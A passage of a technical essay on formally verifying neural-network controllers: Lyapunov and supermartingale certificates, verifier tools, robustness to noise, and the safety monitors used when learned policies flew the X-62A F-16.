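where G is a network that stretches every distance by a factor between 0.5 and 2. V then lies between ‖x‖²/8 and 2‖x‖² for any weights, so the verifier only has to check that it falls. With this design, the pendulum passed in the first round in all five runs.

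Training on counterexamples can produce networks that are hard to verify. Li and colleagues describe an alternative called certified training, which uses the verifier's bounds as part of the loss. On a planar quadrotor, the resulting network was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

### Passing at every sample is not enough

Take the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u with |u| ≤ 1, the function V = |x| and the policy from the first section, which applies u = −1 when x is above 5/6. Suppose training leaves a narrow spike in this policy. Between x = 2.00 and x = 2.01, u rises linearly from −1 to −0.2 and drops back. Three extra ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can produce this spike.

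At x = 2.005, the next state is 2.406 − 0.2 = 2.206, so V rises. V fails to fall only on an interval 0.0025 wide, which a grid of training states at multiples of 0.01 misses. A thousand random states between −4.9 and 4.9 would also all miss it with a probability of about 77%. Yet a plant that starts at about 2.0037 stays there forever, because the input exactly cancels the growth.

A gradient search may also miss the spike, since the gradient elsewhere is unaffected by it. A bound on slopes would help, as it did for the reactor networks. At x = 2, V falls by 0.6. If the engineer knows that this decrease cannot change faster than 160.2 per unit of x, then V is certain to fall at every state within 0.6/160.2 = 0.0037 of x = 2. The spike makes V stop falling at exactly that distance.

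### Bounding a network over a box of states

A verifier can check all the states in a box at once. It computes a lower bound on the decrease F(x) = V(x) − V(x⁺) over the box. If the bound is positive, the box passes. Otherwise, V may fail to decrease somewhere in the box, or the bound may be too loose, so the verifier splits the box and checks each half. This procedure is called branch and bound.

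The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic. Without the spike, x between 2 and 4 gives x⁺ = 1.2x − 1, which lies between 1.4 and 3.8. The decrease is therefore at least 2 − 3.8 = −1.8. The true minimum is 0.2, but interval arithmetic pairs the smallest x with the largest x⁺, although the two never occur together. For a box from a to a + w, the bound is

1 − 0.2a − 1.2w.

It improves as w shrinks, and repeated halving proves the decrease with ten boxes, six of width 0.25 and four of width 0.125.

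The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Li and colleagues explain in their tutorial, uses straight lines as bounds. It keeps x in the formula and finds F(x) = 1 − 0.2x, which is at least 0.2 on the whole box, so no split is necessary. A ReLU unit is harder to bound when its input z can be negative or positive. If z ranges from l to m, the unit's output stays below the line

m(z − l)/(m − l).

For x between 0 and 4, the closed loop is x⁺ = ReLU(1.2x − 1), and the unit's input ranges from −1 to 3.8. The line joining the ReLU's values at these two endpoints gives the bound x⁺ ≤ 0.95x. Therefore F(x) ≥ 0.05x, and V falls everywhere in the box except at the target.

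In a larger network, the program works backwards from the output and replaces each unit with a line above or below it, depending on the sign of the weight that follows. This takes about as long as computing a gradient, and a graphics processor (GPU) can check tens of thousands of boxes at once. When the check fails on a box, a common rule is to split the box along the axis where the bound's slope times the box's width is largest.

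Before splitting the box, α,β-CROWN runs a gradient search for counterexamples and tries to bound the whole box in one pass. It returns "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown". An unknown result is not evidence against the controller. For the policy with the spike, the boxes around x = 2.005 would keep failing verification until the program tested a state inside the interval and found that V rises there.

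Engineers also use SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers such as dReal, which, like Reluplex, either find a violation or prove that none exists. Ledesma Martin and Pauli instead use mixed-integer programming. They assign a binary variable to each ReLU unit that could switch within a cell, and a solver maximises V(x⁺) − V(x) over the cell. A negative maximum proves that V decreases throughout the cell. The encoding is exact for the networks, but for the pendulum's sine they need linear bounds, which they take from α,β-CROWN.

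### From a checked box to a region of attraction

Even if V decreases at every step that starts in a box X, the state may leave X, so the proof gives a region of attraction only for a sublevel set, where V < c, that the state cannot leave. To choose c, Ledesma Martin and Pauli surround X with a slightly larger box that contains every state reachable from X in one step. Let c* be the smallest value of V in the gap between the two boxes. A state in X with V(x) < c* cannot move into the gap, because V would have to rise. The states in X with V(x) < c therefore form a region of attraction for any c below c*.

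They then enlarge X without retraining. They verify successive rings of states around the original box until one fails verification, then recompute c*. For the pendulum with PLNets, this raised the average certified area from 132 to 821 (angle in radians times speed in radians per second).

This method requires V to fall even in the corners of the box, outside the final level set. Li and colleagues drop this requirement. For every x in a box B, they check that

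(V falls by a set fraction and x⁺ lies in B) or V(x) ≥ ρ.

The states in B with V below ρ then form the region of attraction. The condition on x⁺ is needed because a learned V may also be low outside B, and the state could jump there while V decreases.

### Nominal and robust certificates

The conditions so far are nominal, meaning that x⁺ is the next state without disturbance. A robust certificate requires V to decrease for every allowed disturbance, except in a small neighbourhood of the target, where the disturbance keeps the state from settling.

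A loop with one state shows how much can depend on this difference. For positive x, let

x⁺ = x − D(x) + w,

and let the loop behave symmetrically for negative x. D is 0 at x = 0, 0.5 at x = 1, 0.05 at x = 2 and 0.5 at x = 3, with straight lines in between. With w = 0, V = |x| falls by D(x) at every step, so a verifier correctly certifies the whole interval from −3 to 3 as a region of attraction.

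Now let w be 0.14 at every step. V falls only where D(x) exceeds 0.14, and it does not between x = 1.8 and x = 2.2. A trajectory that starts at 3 moves down to 2.2 and stops there, and one that starts at 1.9 moves up to 2.2. Only trajectories that start below 1.8 approach the target, and they settle at 0.28. The region that is safe against every disturbance of this size has shrunk from |x| ≤ 3 to |x| < 1.8.

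The original interval is still robustly invariant because D(3) = 0.5 is much larger than the effect of the disturbance. The nominal check did not reveal the problem because it tested only whether the decrease was positive, and the decrease at x = 2 was positive but only 0.05.

To check the robust condition, a verifier can treat w as another input and search boxes of states and disturbances together, as Li and colleagues describe. This adds dimensions to the search. If the disturbance simply adds to the motion, a formula for the worst case avoids them. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, use

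V̇ ≤ ∇V · f(x, π(x)) + ‖∇V · G‖ · ε(x),

where ε(x) is the largest disturbance at state x and G describes how it enters the plant.

### What enlarges the certified region

A proof may cover far fewer states than the controller can handle. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, measured how much of this gap comes from the method of proof. Their plant is a simulated 150-gram pendulum half a metre long. The motor's torque limit of 0.75 newton-metres is only about 2% above gravity's largest torque. A disturbance d of up to a tenth of this limit adds to the motor's torque. The policy has two internal states in addition to the pendulum's two, so V depends on four states.

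They require the state to stay in the level set for every allowed disturbance, and they also require

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ γ²d² − ‖p‖², with γ = 100,

where p contains the pendulum's angle and speed. Summed over time, this limits the total squared deviation to V(x₀) plus 10,000 times the total squared disturbance. The limit is loose. Under a constant push of the largest allowed size, it permits a root-mean-square deviation of 7.5 (in combined radians and radians per second), so the invariance of the region is the more useful part of the result.

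The comparison method uses linear matrix inequalities (LMIs), which replace the sine and the torque limit with simple bounds that hold throughout a region. A second experiment replaces the disturbance with an error of up to 25% in the motor's output. Areas are in radians times radians per second.

| Method | Area with disturbance | Total time | Area with motor error | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
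| LMI, initial controller and V | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| α,β-CROWN, same controller and V | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| After training V | 10.8 | 36 min | 7.1 | 106 min |
| After training both | 12.5 | 32 min | 8.1 | 115 min |

The final region with disturbance is 78 times as large as the one from the LMI method. Most of the gain came from switching to α,β-CROWN, which enlarged the region 51-fold for the same controller and the same V. Training both networks enlarged it by a further 52%.

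The verifier is only slightly conservative. For the trained networks, it certified an area of 12.5, and a gradient search found no violation up to an area of 13.1. The verifier's loose bounds therefore exclude at most about 5% of the area available with this V, although a different V might give a larger certified area.

The second experiment covers every constant motor gain between 0.75 and 1.25, as well as gains that change from step to step. Doyle's optimal controller became unstable at a gain just above 1.01, but it had to estimate the state from a noisy measurement, whereas this policy receives the exact angle and speed.

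The form of V also affects the size of the certified region. For the pendulum, Ledesma Martin and Pauli certified an average area of 821 with PLNets, 324 with a quadratic V and 194 with an ordinary network. For the vehicle, the quadratic V did best, with 56 compared with 24 for PLNets, so a more flexible V does not always give a larger region. In a single run on the pendulum, reducing the largest stretching factor of G from 2 to 1 raised the area from 558 to 1,511. With a lower factor, the level sets are rounder and fill more of the square that the verifier checks.

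These areas are not comparable with the 12.5 of Junnarkar and colleagues, even though the pendulum has the same mass and length, because Ledesma Martin and Pauli allow no disturbance and their motor is eight times as strong. Their original box also covers angles of up to 12 radians, nearly two full turns, so it includes the same physical position more than once.

### The cost of more states

As with the reactor's training grid, the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of states. Wei and colleagues slow this growth with tighter bounds. They use networks with limited slopes, for which they can also bound the second and third derivatives. For a smooth function Φ and a box with half-widths v, one of their bounds is

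Φ(centre) − |gradient at the centre| · v − ½H‖v‖²,

where H limits the second derivative. The uncertain part shrinks with the square of the box size. To reach a precision δ with n states, the worst-case number of boxes grows like (1/δ)^(n/2), compared with (1/δ)^n if only the slope of Φ is known. For four states and δ = 0.001, these terms are a million and a trillion.

The method was tested on six simulated systems. The certificates prove that the state ends up near the target, but not that it reaches the target exactly. The times below are for checking on a GPU that V decreases, when V has one hidden layer of 128 units.

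| System | States | Disturbance | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Torque of 0.1 N·m plus friction | 0.7 s |
| Vehicle on a circular path | 2 | Turning-rate error of 0.1 rad/s | 1.9 s |
| Third-order test system | 3 | 0.1 on one state's rate of change | 1.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Friction of 0.02 N | 13 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Sideways acceleration of 0.003 m/s² | 8.4 min |
| Robot arm | 8 | Vertical force of 0.025 N | 9.5 h |

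On the pendulum, two of dReal's four runs finished within an hour, taking about 16 minutes. On the cart-pole, dReal did not finish within four hours.

The claims are also weaker for larger systems. The certified region covers 72% of the pendulum's state box but only 5.4% of the cart-pole's. The certificate for the 2-kilogram quadrotor covers steady sideways forces only up to 0.006 newtons, the weight of about half a gram. For the robot arm, whose links weigh 4 kilograms, the limit is the weight of 2.5 grams.

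The time grew by a factor of 68 from six states to eight. If each further pair of states multiplied it by the same factor, a system with 12 states, such as a quadrotor in three dimensions, would take about five years. This is a rough extrapolation, because the systems differ in more than their number of states. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that scaling to very large systems remains a fundamental challenge.

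For plants with two to four states, a robust certificate is worth the computing time because it covers the constant and reactive disturbances that random tests tend to miss. The proof for the robot arm is just as rigorous, but it is of little use to an operator who needs the arm to pick things up. That operator would learn more from tests with realistic loads, although these would leave some disturbances untested.

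### The plant in the proof and the real plant

The proof applies to the equations that the verifier receives. Ledesma Martin and Pauli approximate the pendulum's motion in steps of 0.05 seconds, and assume that the angle changes at a constant speed during each step. At full torque, their motor accelerates the pendulum by 160 radians per second squared. The angle after one step is then off by

½ · 160 · 0.05² = 0.2 radians,

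or about 11 degrees. A nominal certificate does not allow for any such error. With the weaker motor and the shorter step of 0.01 seconds that Junnarkar and colleagues use, the same calculation gives only 0.001 radians. Even this is not formally covered, because their disturbance acts on the pendulum's speed and this error is in its angle. Wei and colleagues avoid the problem by working in continuous time, but their policy must then react without delay.

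Wei and colleagues point out that when the disturbance includes the model's error, the guarantee is only as strong as the bound on that error. If the bound is estimated from data, the stability claim holds only with the bound's confidence level, as it did for the linear plants estimated from experiments.

Each proof also covers only disturbances in the directions it models. The quadrotor's certificate covers a sideways acceleration but not vertical gusts, and the arm's covers a vertical force but not a sideways push. All three papers assume that the policy's inputs are measured exactly, so their proofs don't cover sensor errors like those that made the walking robot fall unless the engineer adds them.

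### Gaps in the check

V and its decrease both approach zero at the target, so even a tiny numerical error there can reverse the sign of the result. All three papers therefore leave out a small neighbourhood of the target when they check the decrease. Ledesma Martin and Pauli state that, for this reason, their proof does not establish asymptotic stability. An engineer may be able to cover the omitted neighbourhood with a separate proof for the linearised loop.

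Junnarkar and colleagues also rely on sampling when they shrink the box to fit the level set, which makes the check faster. They locate the level set by sampling states and adding a small margin. If the samples miss part of the level set, the verifier never checks that part. They could avoid this risk because their V always lies between 0.5 and 1.5 times a quadratic function. The ellipsoid where this quadratic function is at most 2ρ therefore contains the whole level set, and a box around it would be safe to use, though larger and slower to check.

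The algorithm of Wei and colleagues stops and reports success in two cases. If its lower bound on the required quantity is at least zero, the proof is complete. If its upper and lower bounds are within 10⁻⁶ of each other and the upper bound is not negative, it has proved only that any violation is smaller than 10⁻⁶. For the quadrotor, they require V to decrease at a rate of 10⁻⁶ times the distance from the target, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ per second at the closest states checked. V could therefore rise slightly at some of these states if the algorithm stops in the second case. Requiring a decrease larger than the tolerance would fix this.

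Computers also round every result. In 32-bit arithmetic, which GPU programs often use, neighbouring numbers just above 1 are 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart, the same size as that required decrease. A proof with such a small margin is trustworthy only if the verifier uses more digits or rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. With a margin of 0.001, ordinary rounding would rarely matter. The computer that runs the policy also rounds, but a robust certificate can cover this rounding error as another small disturbance of the input.

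The verifier's own code could contain errors. When Wei and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on their decrease condition, it handled the pendulum but returned undefined numbers for four of the other five systems and failed with an internal error on the fifth. Such failures are visible and only leave the engineer without a proof. An error that makes a lower bound too high is more dangerous, because the verifier could then certify an unstable controller without warning. The engineer can guard against this by searching the certified region for counterexamples or rechecking the final boxes with a second, simpler program.

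## Proving a probability for a controller under random noise

The robust certificates in the previous section require V to decrease for every disturbance up to a fixed size. Gaussian noise, the usual model of random disturbances, has no such limit. Take the plant from the first section, x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w with |u| ≤ 1, and let w be Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 and independent from step to step. Near the target, the policy cancels the state, so the next state is simply w. At 100 steps a second, the state falls outside |x| ≤ 0.8 (four standard deviations) about once every 2.6 minutes. Widening the set makes exits rarer but doesn't prevent them. The state will eventually pass 5, where the input can no longer bring it back, although the expected wait is far longer than the age of the universe.

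No bounded set is therefore robustly invariant for this plant, but an engineer can still prove a probability for the controller. The proof uses the distribution of the noise rather than test runs, as in the collision-avoidance work of Katz and colleagues. Their calculation needed millions of cells to cover 40 seconds, whereas a single function of the state can cover every starting state in a set for unlimited time.

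### A function that decreases on average

A supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair or unfavourable game. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, trained networks V with this property to prove stability with probability 1. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, added an unsafe region. Their certificate, a reach-avoid supermartingale, satisfies

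V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere,
V(x) ≤ 1 at every allowed start,
V(x) ≥ 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe region,
average of V(x⁺) over the noise ≤ V(x) − ε outside the target, wherever V(x) ≤ 1/(1 − p),

for some ε > 0. They prove that the state then reaches the target without entering the unsafe region with probability at least p.

For p = 0.99, V must be at least 100 in the unsafe region. Stop each run when the state reaches the target or V reaches 100, and let M_k be the value of V at step k, or its final value if the run has already stopped. The average of M_k never increases, so it is at most 1. Let q be the probability that V has reached 100 by step k. Those runs contribute at least 100q to the average, and no run contributes less than zero. Therefore

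100q ≤ average of M_k ≤ 1,

and q is at most 1%. This holds for every k, so the chance of ever becoming unsafe before reaching the target is also at most 1%.

The argument so far doesn't rule out runs that never reach either region, but the constant ε does. At each step, the average of M_k falls by at least ε times the probability that the run is still going, and it cannot fall below zero. A run therefore lasts at most 1/ε steps on average, so it ends with probability 1, and it ends at the target with probability at least 99%.

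For the plant above, let the target be |x| ≤ 5/6, the unsafe region |x| ≥ 4 and the allowed starts |x| ≤ 3.4. A suitable certificate is

V(x) = e^(9(|x| − 3.4)).

For positive x outside the target, x⁺ = 1.2x − 1 + w. The average of e^(9w) is e^1.62, so one step multiplies V on average by about

e^(1.8x − 7.38),

which is at most 0.84 for x up to 4. V can rise in a single step, but on average it falls by at least 16%. In the unsafe region V is at least e^5.4, or 221, so the failure probability is at most 1/221, or 0.45%, from every allowed start. This bound is loose. Adding up the Gaussian tail probabilities step by step gives less than 0.01% for a start at 3.4.

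### Training a network and checking it on a grid

For most plants, nobody can write down a suitable V by hand. Chatterjee, Henzinger and colleagues describe how to train one together with the policy in *A Learner-Verifier Framework for Neural Network Controllers and Certificates of Stochastic Systems* (2023). As with the learned Lyapunov functions, a verifier searches for violations and adds them to the training data. The new difficulty is computing the average of V over the noise, which has no known formula when V is a neural network. During training, the mean over a few sampled disturbances is enough. The proof needs an upper bound, so the verifier divides the possible disturbances into cells, multiplies the largest V in each cell by the cell's probability, and adds up the results. To handle Gaussian noise, it first rewrites each component as a function of a uniform random number between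 0 and 1, a range that finitely many cells can cover.

The verifier does this only at the points of a grid, so it needs a margin for the states in between. Let every state x lie within τ of a grid point x̃, and let L_V, L_π and L_f be Lipschitz constants of V, the policy and the plant. Moving from x̃ to x changes V by at most L_V·τ. It changes the next state by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and V at the next state by L_V times as much. If V falls on average by more than

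τ · L_V · (1 + L_f(1 + L_π))

at x̃, it therefore also falls at x.

Ansaripour and colleagues used this check on a linear system with two states and a limited input. Their training penalises Lipschitz constants above 4 for the policy and 8 for V, and the plant's constant is 1. With τ = 0.0007, V must then fall by 0.034 at each grid point. Suppose the noise is divided into four cells with probabilities of 12.5%, 37.5%, 37.5% and 12.5%, and the largest values of V in them are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4. The average of V is then at most 1.075. If V is 1.1 at the grid point, the proven fall is only 0.025, so the point fails the check. Smaller noise cells or a finer grid might allow it to pass.

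The grid spacing implies about 2,000 points per axis, or 4 million in total. Three states at the same spacing would need 8 billion.

### Results on small systems

Žikelić and colleagues certified policies for three simulated tasks. They compared their method with one that trains V only to reach the target and then checks how high V is in the unsafe region.

| Task | Safety considered afterwards | Safety included in training |
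|---|---|---|
| Linear system with two states | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Avoiding two obstacles | No certificate | 90.4% |

These are the highest probabilities that the method could prove, and the true ones may be much higher. When the starting policies were trained with only 20 rounds of reinforcement learning instead of 100, the method could not certify any of the three without changing them. When it could adjust them, it proved probabilities of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for obstacle avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum.

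Such a failure does not show that a policy is unsafe. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (2025), which extends certificates to more complex tasks for plants with polynomial equations, notes that most of these certificates are incomplete, so a property can hold even when no certificate of that type exists.

A guarantee of 93.3% still allows one run in 15 to fail, but a stronger guarantee makes the certificate V harder to check. For a failure probability of one in a million, V must rise from 1 at the start to a million in the unsafe region, so its Lipschitz constant is large and the grid has to be very fine. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) uses certificates in logarithmic form, which only have to rise from 0 to 13.8.

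### A gap in the proof of permanent stability

A reach-avoid guarantee ends when the state reaches the target. Ansaripour and colleagues wanted to prove that the state eventually stays in a region with probability 1, even if noise can push it out again. Their certificate is a function V that must fall on average by ε at each step wherever V is at least some threshold M. Outside the region, V must be at least M + L_V·Δ + δ, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V, Δ is the largest distance the state can move in one step, and δ is positive. They trained certificates for a linear system in 61 minutes and for a pendulum in 44 minutes.

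Their theorem does not follow from these conditions. The proof correctly shows that the state always returns to the set where V ≤ M. It then claims that from there, the state leaves the region with a probability of at most

p = (M + L_V·Δ)/(M + L_V·Δ + δ),

so that N departures have a probability of at most p^N. But p limits the risk of only one excursion from the set. The state can return and set out again any number of times.

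A random walk on the numbers 0, 1, 2, … is a counterexample to the theorem. From 0 it always moves to 1. From any other number it moves down with probability 0.6 and up with probability 0.4. With V(x) = x and M = Δ = δ = 1, it meets every condition for the region {0, 1, 2}, because V falls by an average of 0.2 per step from 1 or higher and is at least 3 outside the region. The theorem therefore implies that the walk eventually stays in the region. It does not, because it keeps returning to 1, and each time it has a 16% chance of moving up twice in a row to 3. In the long run it spends 37% of its time outside the region.

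The certificates prove that the state keeps returning and that each excursion stays inside the region with probability at least 1 − p. For the pendulum p was 0.97, so the guaranteed probability is only 3%. The two policies may well be stable, since their noise is small and bounded (at most 0.005 radians per step for the pendulum's angle), and a robust certificate could settle whether they are. The pendulum's region also covers 98% of the allowed states, including some in which the pendulum hangs almost straight down instead of standing upright, although the learned V identifies a smaller set within it.

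### Three to ten states in 2026

Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, work in continuous time, where noise acts at every instant. For a plant with one state, drift f and noise strength g, the average rate of change of V is

f·V′ + ½g²·V″.

The second term appears because random movements in both directions raise the average of V where its graph curves upwards. As in the certified training mentioned in the previous section, Kong and colleagues train the network on bounds. These bounds cover this rate and V itself over each cell of states. When the loss reaches zero, every condition holds in every cell, so the proof is complete without a separate verifier.

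All the results below are for a reach-avoid probability of 95%. Geometric Brownian motion is a mathematical test system whose noise depends on the state.

| System | States | Policy trained too? | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | No | 7,319 | 11 min |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | No | 61,228 | 71 min |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | No | 342,208 | 32 h |
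| Lorenz system (chaotic) | 3 | Yes | 68,502 | 3.9 h |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | Yes | 167,411 | 23 h |

An earlier method that checks the network only after training ran out of memory at three states. With the newer method, adding a fifth state multiplied the proof time by 27. If adding a sixth did the same, the proof would take about five weeks.

In simulation, all runs with the trained policies succeeded. Ninety successful runs would show with 99% confidence that the success probability is at least 95%, and running them takes far less than 23 hours. However, that estimate would be an average over the starting states, whereas the proof gives at least 95% from each one.

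For a system with ten state variables, Kong and colleagues replace the cells with random samples. They train the last layer of V so that the conditions hold at a million sampled states, which takes 94 seconds. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions then fail on at most 0.013% of the states, measured under the sampling distribution. Kong and colleagues make clear that the reported reach-avoid probability of 0.999994 holds only if the conditions hold at every state. The probability is therefore unproven, and it is not estimated from simulated runs.

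The remaining 0.013% could matter. In the previous section, a spike in the policy trapped the plant even though it affected only 0.026% of the states. A small volume can also be wide in ten dimensions. If the sampling is uniform, a cube with 0.013% of the domain's volume has sides 41% as long as the domain's.

### When the noise differs from the model

The 0.45% bound for the one-state plant assumes independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The table shows results for a starting state of 3.4 when this assumption is wrong.

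| Noise | Chance of reaching 4 before the target |
|---|---|
| Independent at each step, standard deviation 0.2 | At most 0.45% |
| Independent at each step, standard deviation 0.4 | At most 22% |
| One random value per run, standard deviation 0.2 | 5.5% |
| Chosen by an opponent, up to 0.4 | 100% |

With the larger noise, the original V no longer falls on average for states above 1.4, and 22% is the best bound that any V of the same exponential form can give.

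In the third row, the noise at each step has the assumed distribution but stays constant for the whole run. The plant fails whenever that constant value exceeds 0.32, which is 1.6 standard deviations. A histogram of measured disturbances would not show that the noise is constant within a run, so an engineer also needs to check for correlation over time, which was common in the walking robot's sensor errors.

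The opponent needs only a constant push of 0.4, which takes the state from 3.4 past 4 in six steps.

A proven probability is most useful when the noise is well measured and independent, as the electronic noise in a sensor often is. For a steady wind or a wrong parameter, a robust certificate is the better choice. If the distribution is only roughly known, the proof can cover a set of distributions. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) cites a method that takes this approach to design reach-avoid controllers for plants that switch between modes.

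### Failure rates per step and per hour

A failure probability means little without its unit of time. Suppose a controller fails with a probability of one in a million at each step, independently of the other steps. At 100 steps a second, an hour has 360,000 steps, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^360,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.36) ≈ 30%.

Without independence, the chance could be as high as 36%, or much lower if the failures come in clusters. To limit the risk to one in a thousand per hour, the engineer would need a failure probability of about 3 in a billion per step.

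A reach-avoid certificate has no time limit, but it covers only one run from a starting state to the target. If each run has a 1% chance of failing and a machine makes 100 independent runs a day, the machine has a 63% chance of failing at least once on any given day.

Many controllers never finish their task, and under Gaussian noise of constant strength they leave any bounded safe set sooner or later. For them, the engineer can prove a probability only for a limited time. One way is to let V rise by a small amount c per step on average. If V is at most 1 at the start and at least 100 in the unsafe region, the argument above gives a failure probability of at most

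(1 + cT)/100

over T steps. With c = 0.00001 and 100 steps a second, this is 4.6% for an hour and 87% for a day.

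## Learned policies in aircraft

The simulated F-16 in *Robustness to Adversarial Attacks in Learning-Enabled Controllers* by Xiong, Zhu and colleagues (2020) is a much larger plant than those with certificates in the previous two sections. It has 16 state variables, twice as many as the robot arm whose Lyapunov certificate took 9.5 hours to check. If each additional pair of state variables again multiplied the time by 68, the same check would take about 23,000 years for the F-16.

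Learned policies have flown a real F-16 since December 2022. The public accounts of these flights contain no proof about the networks. Safety depended instead on an older system that switches the network off near a limit and hands control to a pilot.

### From simulated dogfights to real ones

The aircraft is the X-62A, or VISTA, a two-seat F-16 on which the US Air Force Test Pilot School tests flight-control systems. The policies came from Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA started in 2019 to develop autonomy that pilots can trust. ACE used the dogfight, or air combat within visual range, as its test problem.

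In August 2020, the policy that won a simulated contest between policies beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the policies had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the programme added structural limits before the first real flights.

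DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) names four developers that flew different algorithms on the X-62A in December 2022: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. The opponents and weapons were simulated. DARPA's programme manager, Ryan Hefron, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations. The Air Force Research Laboratory counts 12 flights between 1 and 16 December. ACE shared these flights with a programme on combat beyond visual range.

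Learned policies first flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot over two weeks in September 2023. They began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose engagements. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If this was their closing speed, a wrong turn at that distance would have left little more than a second to react.

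DARPA's announcements do not list the policies' inputs and outputs, but related work shows what such a policy can command. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a network trained by reinforcement learning flies a simulated X-62A by setting engine power, roll rate and load factor (lift divided by weight, which the pilot feels as g-force). On the real aircraft, a module called SACS converts commands of this kind for lower-level software, which moves the elevator, ailerons and rudder (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, 2026). The ACE policies therefore probably chose manoeuvres and left fast stabilisation to conventional control laws.

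Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* gives the most detail on training. The company's policies fought millions of simulated dogfights a day against a league of increasingly capable opponents. Before a policy could fly, the company expected it to win more than 90% of fights it started in an attacking position and lose fewer than 10% of those it started on the defensive. The goal for safety violations was "near-zero".

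In early flights, test pilots found a flaw that had not appeared in simulation: the policy closed in too aggressively before firing its gun. Engineers added a rule that ties the closing speed to the distance from the target and retrained the policy, which behaved better on later flights. This corrected a known fault but did not limit what the retrained policy might do in situations that had not yet been flown.

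### Limits, monitors and safety pilots

The X-62A has a system of "safety trips" that dates from the 1990s. It monitors more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news service The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disengages the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The Test Pilot School upgraded the aircraft's computers for machine learning but left the safety trips unchanged.

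Calspan's *X-62A Completes First Successful VSS Flight* (2022) explains that the experimental software runs alongside the original flight-control computer instead of replacing it. If the network fails, the aircraft therefore still has a working conventional controller. The safety pilot can also disengage the network at any time.

Rules for the exercise added further limits. Shield AI's criteria for stopping a fight included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet. Test planners can also restrict the conditions under which a network has control. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses the hazards of a planned test in which a network flies one of two aircraft in formation. The plan allows only daytime flights without adversaries, and engineers must simulate every scenario beforehand.

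Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the policies were "completely unproven robots", but he also said every flight counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight. Both statements can be true if the safety trips work regardless of what the network does.

### What the flights can and cannot support

Kohler said safety pilots never had to disengage a policy during the dogfights, and Hefron said the same of the earlier flights. These statements cover only the pilots' own interventions, so automatic trips may still have disengaged a policy.

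Hefron declined to say who won the dogfights because the results are classified. The public accounts also omit how many dogfights were flown, how many safety trips occurred, and how many times a policy broke a training rule. Without these figures, outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

Kohler counts 21 test flights in total, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 before the dogfights began. If a single unchanged policy had made 21 independent flights without a takeover, the calculation from the first section would support a takeover probability of at most 20% per flight, at 99% confidence. This bound does not apply to any one ACE policy, because pilots switched between policies on board and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights.

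### The flights up to 2026

DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) says that the combat tests were continuing that year. Hatch and Kozaitis report in *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards* that Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall sat in the front seat during a flight on 2 May 2024. According to Shield AI, he watched a policy fight a human-piloted F-16.

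Lockheed Martin then used the aircraft to test a policy for evading missiles. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports more than 100 test points for the policy, which was first trained on billions of simulated missions. Engineers corrected the policy and loaded the new version into the aircraft within hours. They also tested algorithms that measure how closely the policy's behaviour in flight matches its behaviour in simulation. This comparison could reveal distribution shift during a flight, but the company has not published results from it.

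In April 2026, the school ran two further programmes, which Kohler describes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. In one, a policy used an infrared sensor on the aircraft to find and intercept a real target. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights. Earlier policies had received simulated target data. This test was harder because real measurements contain the kind of sensor error that made the simulated robots and the walking robot fail. The success rate cannot be calculated because the company does not give the number of attempts.

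The other programme tested an outside developer's policy, along with "enhanced safety rules" that stop an autonomous aircraft from crossing limits set by the user. Most of these accounts come from the organisations that built or flew the policies, and none includes an independent evaluation.

### A monitor and a trusted backup

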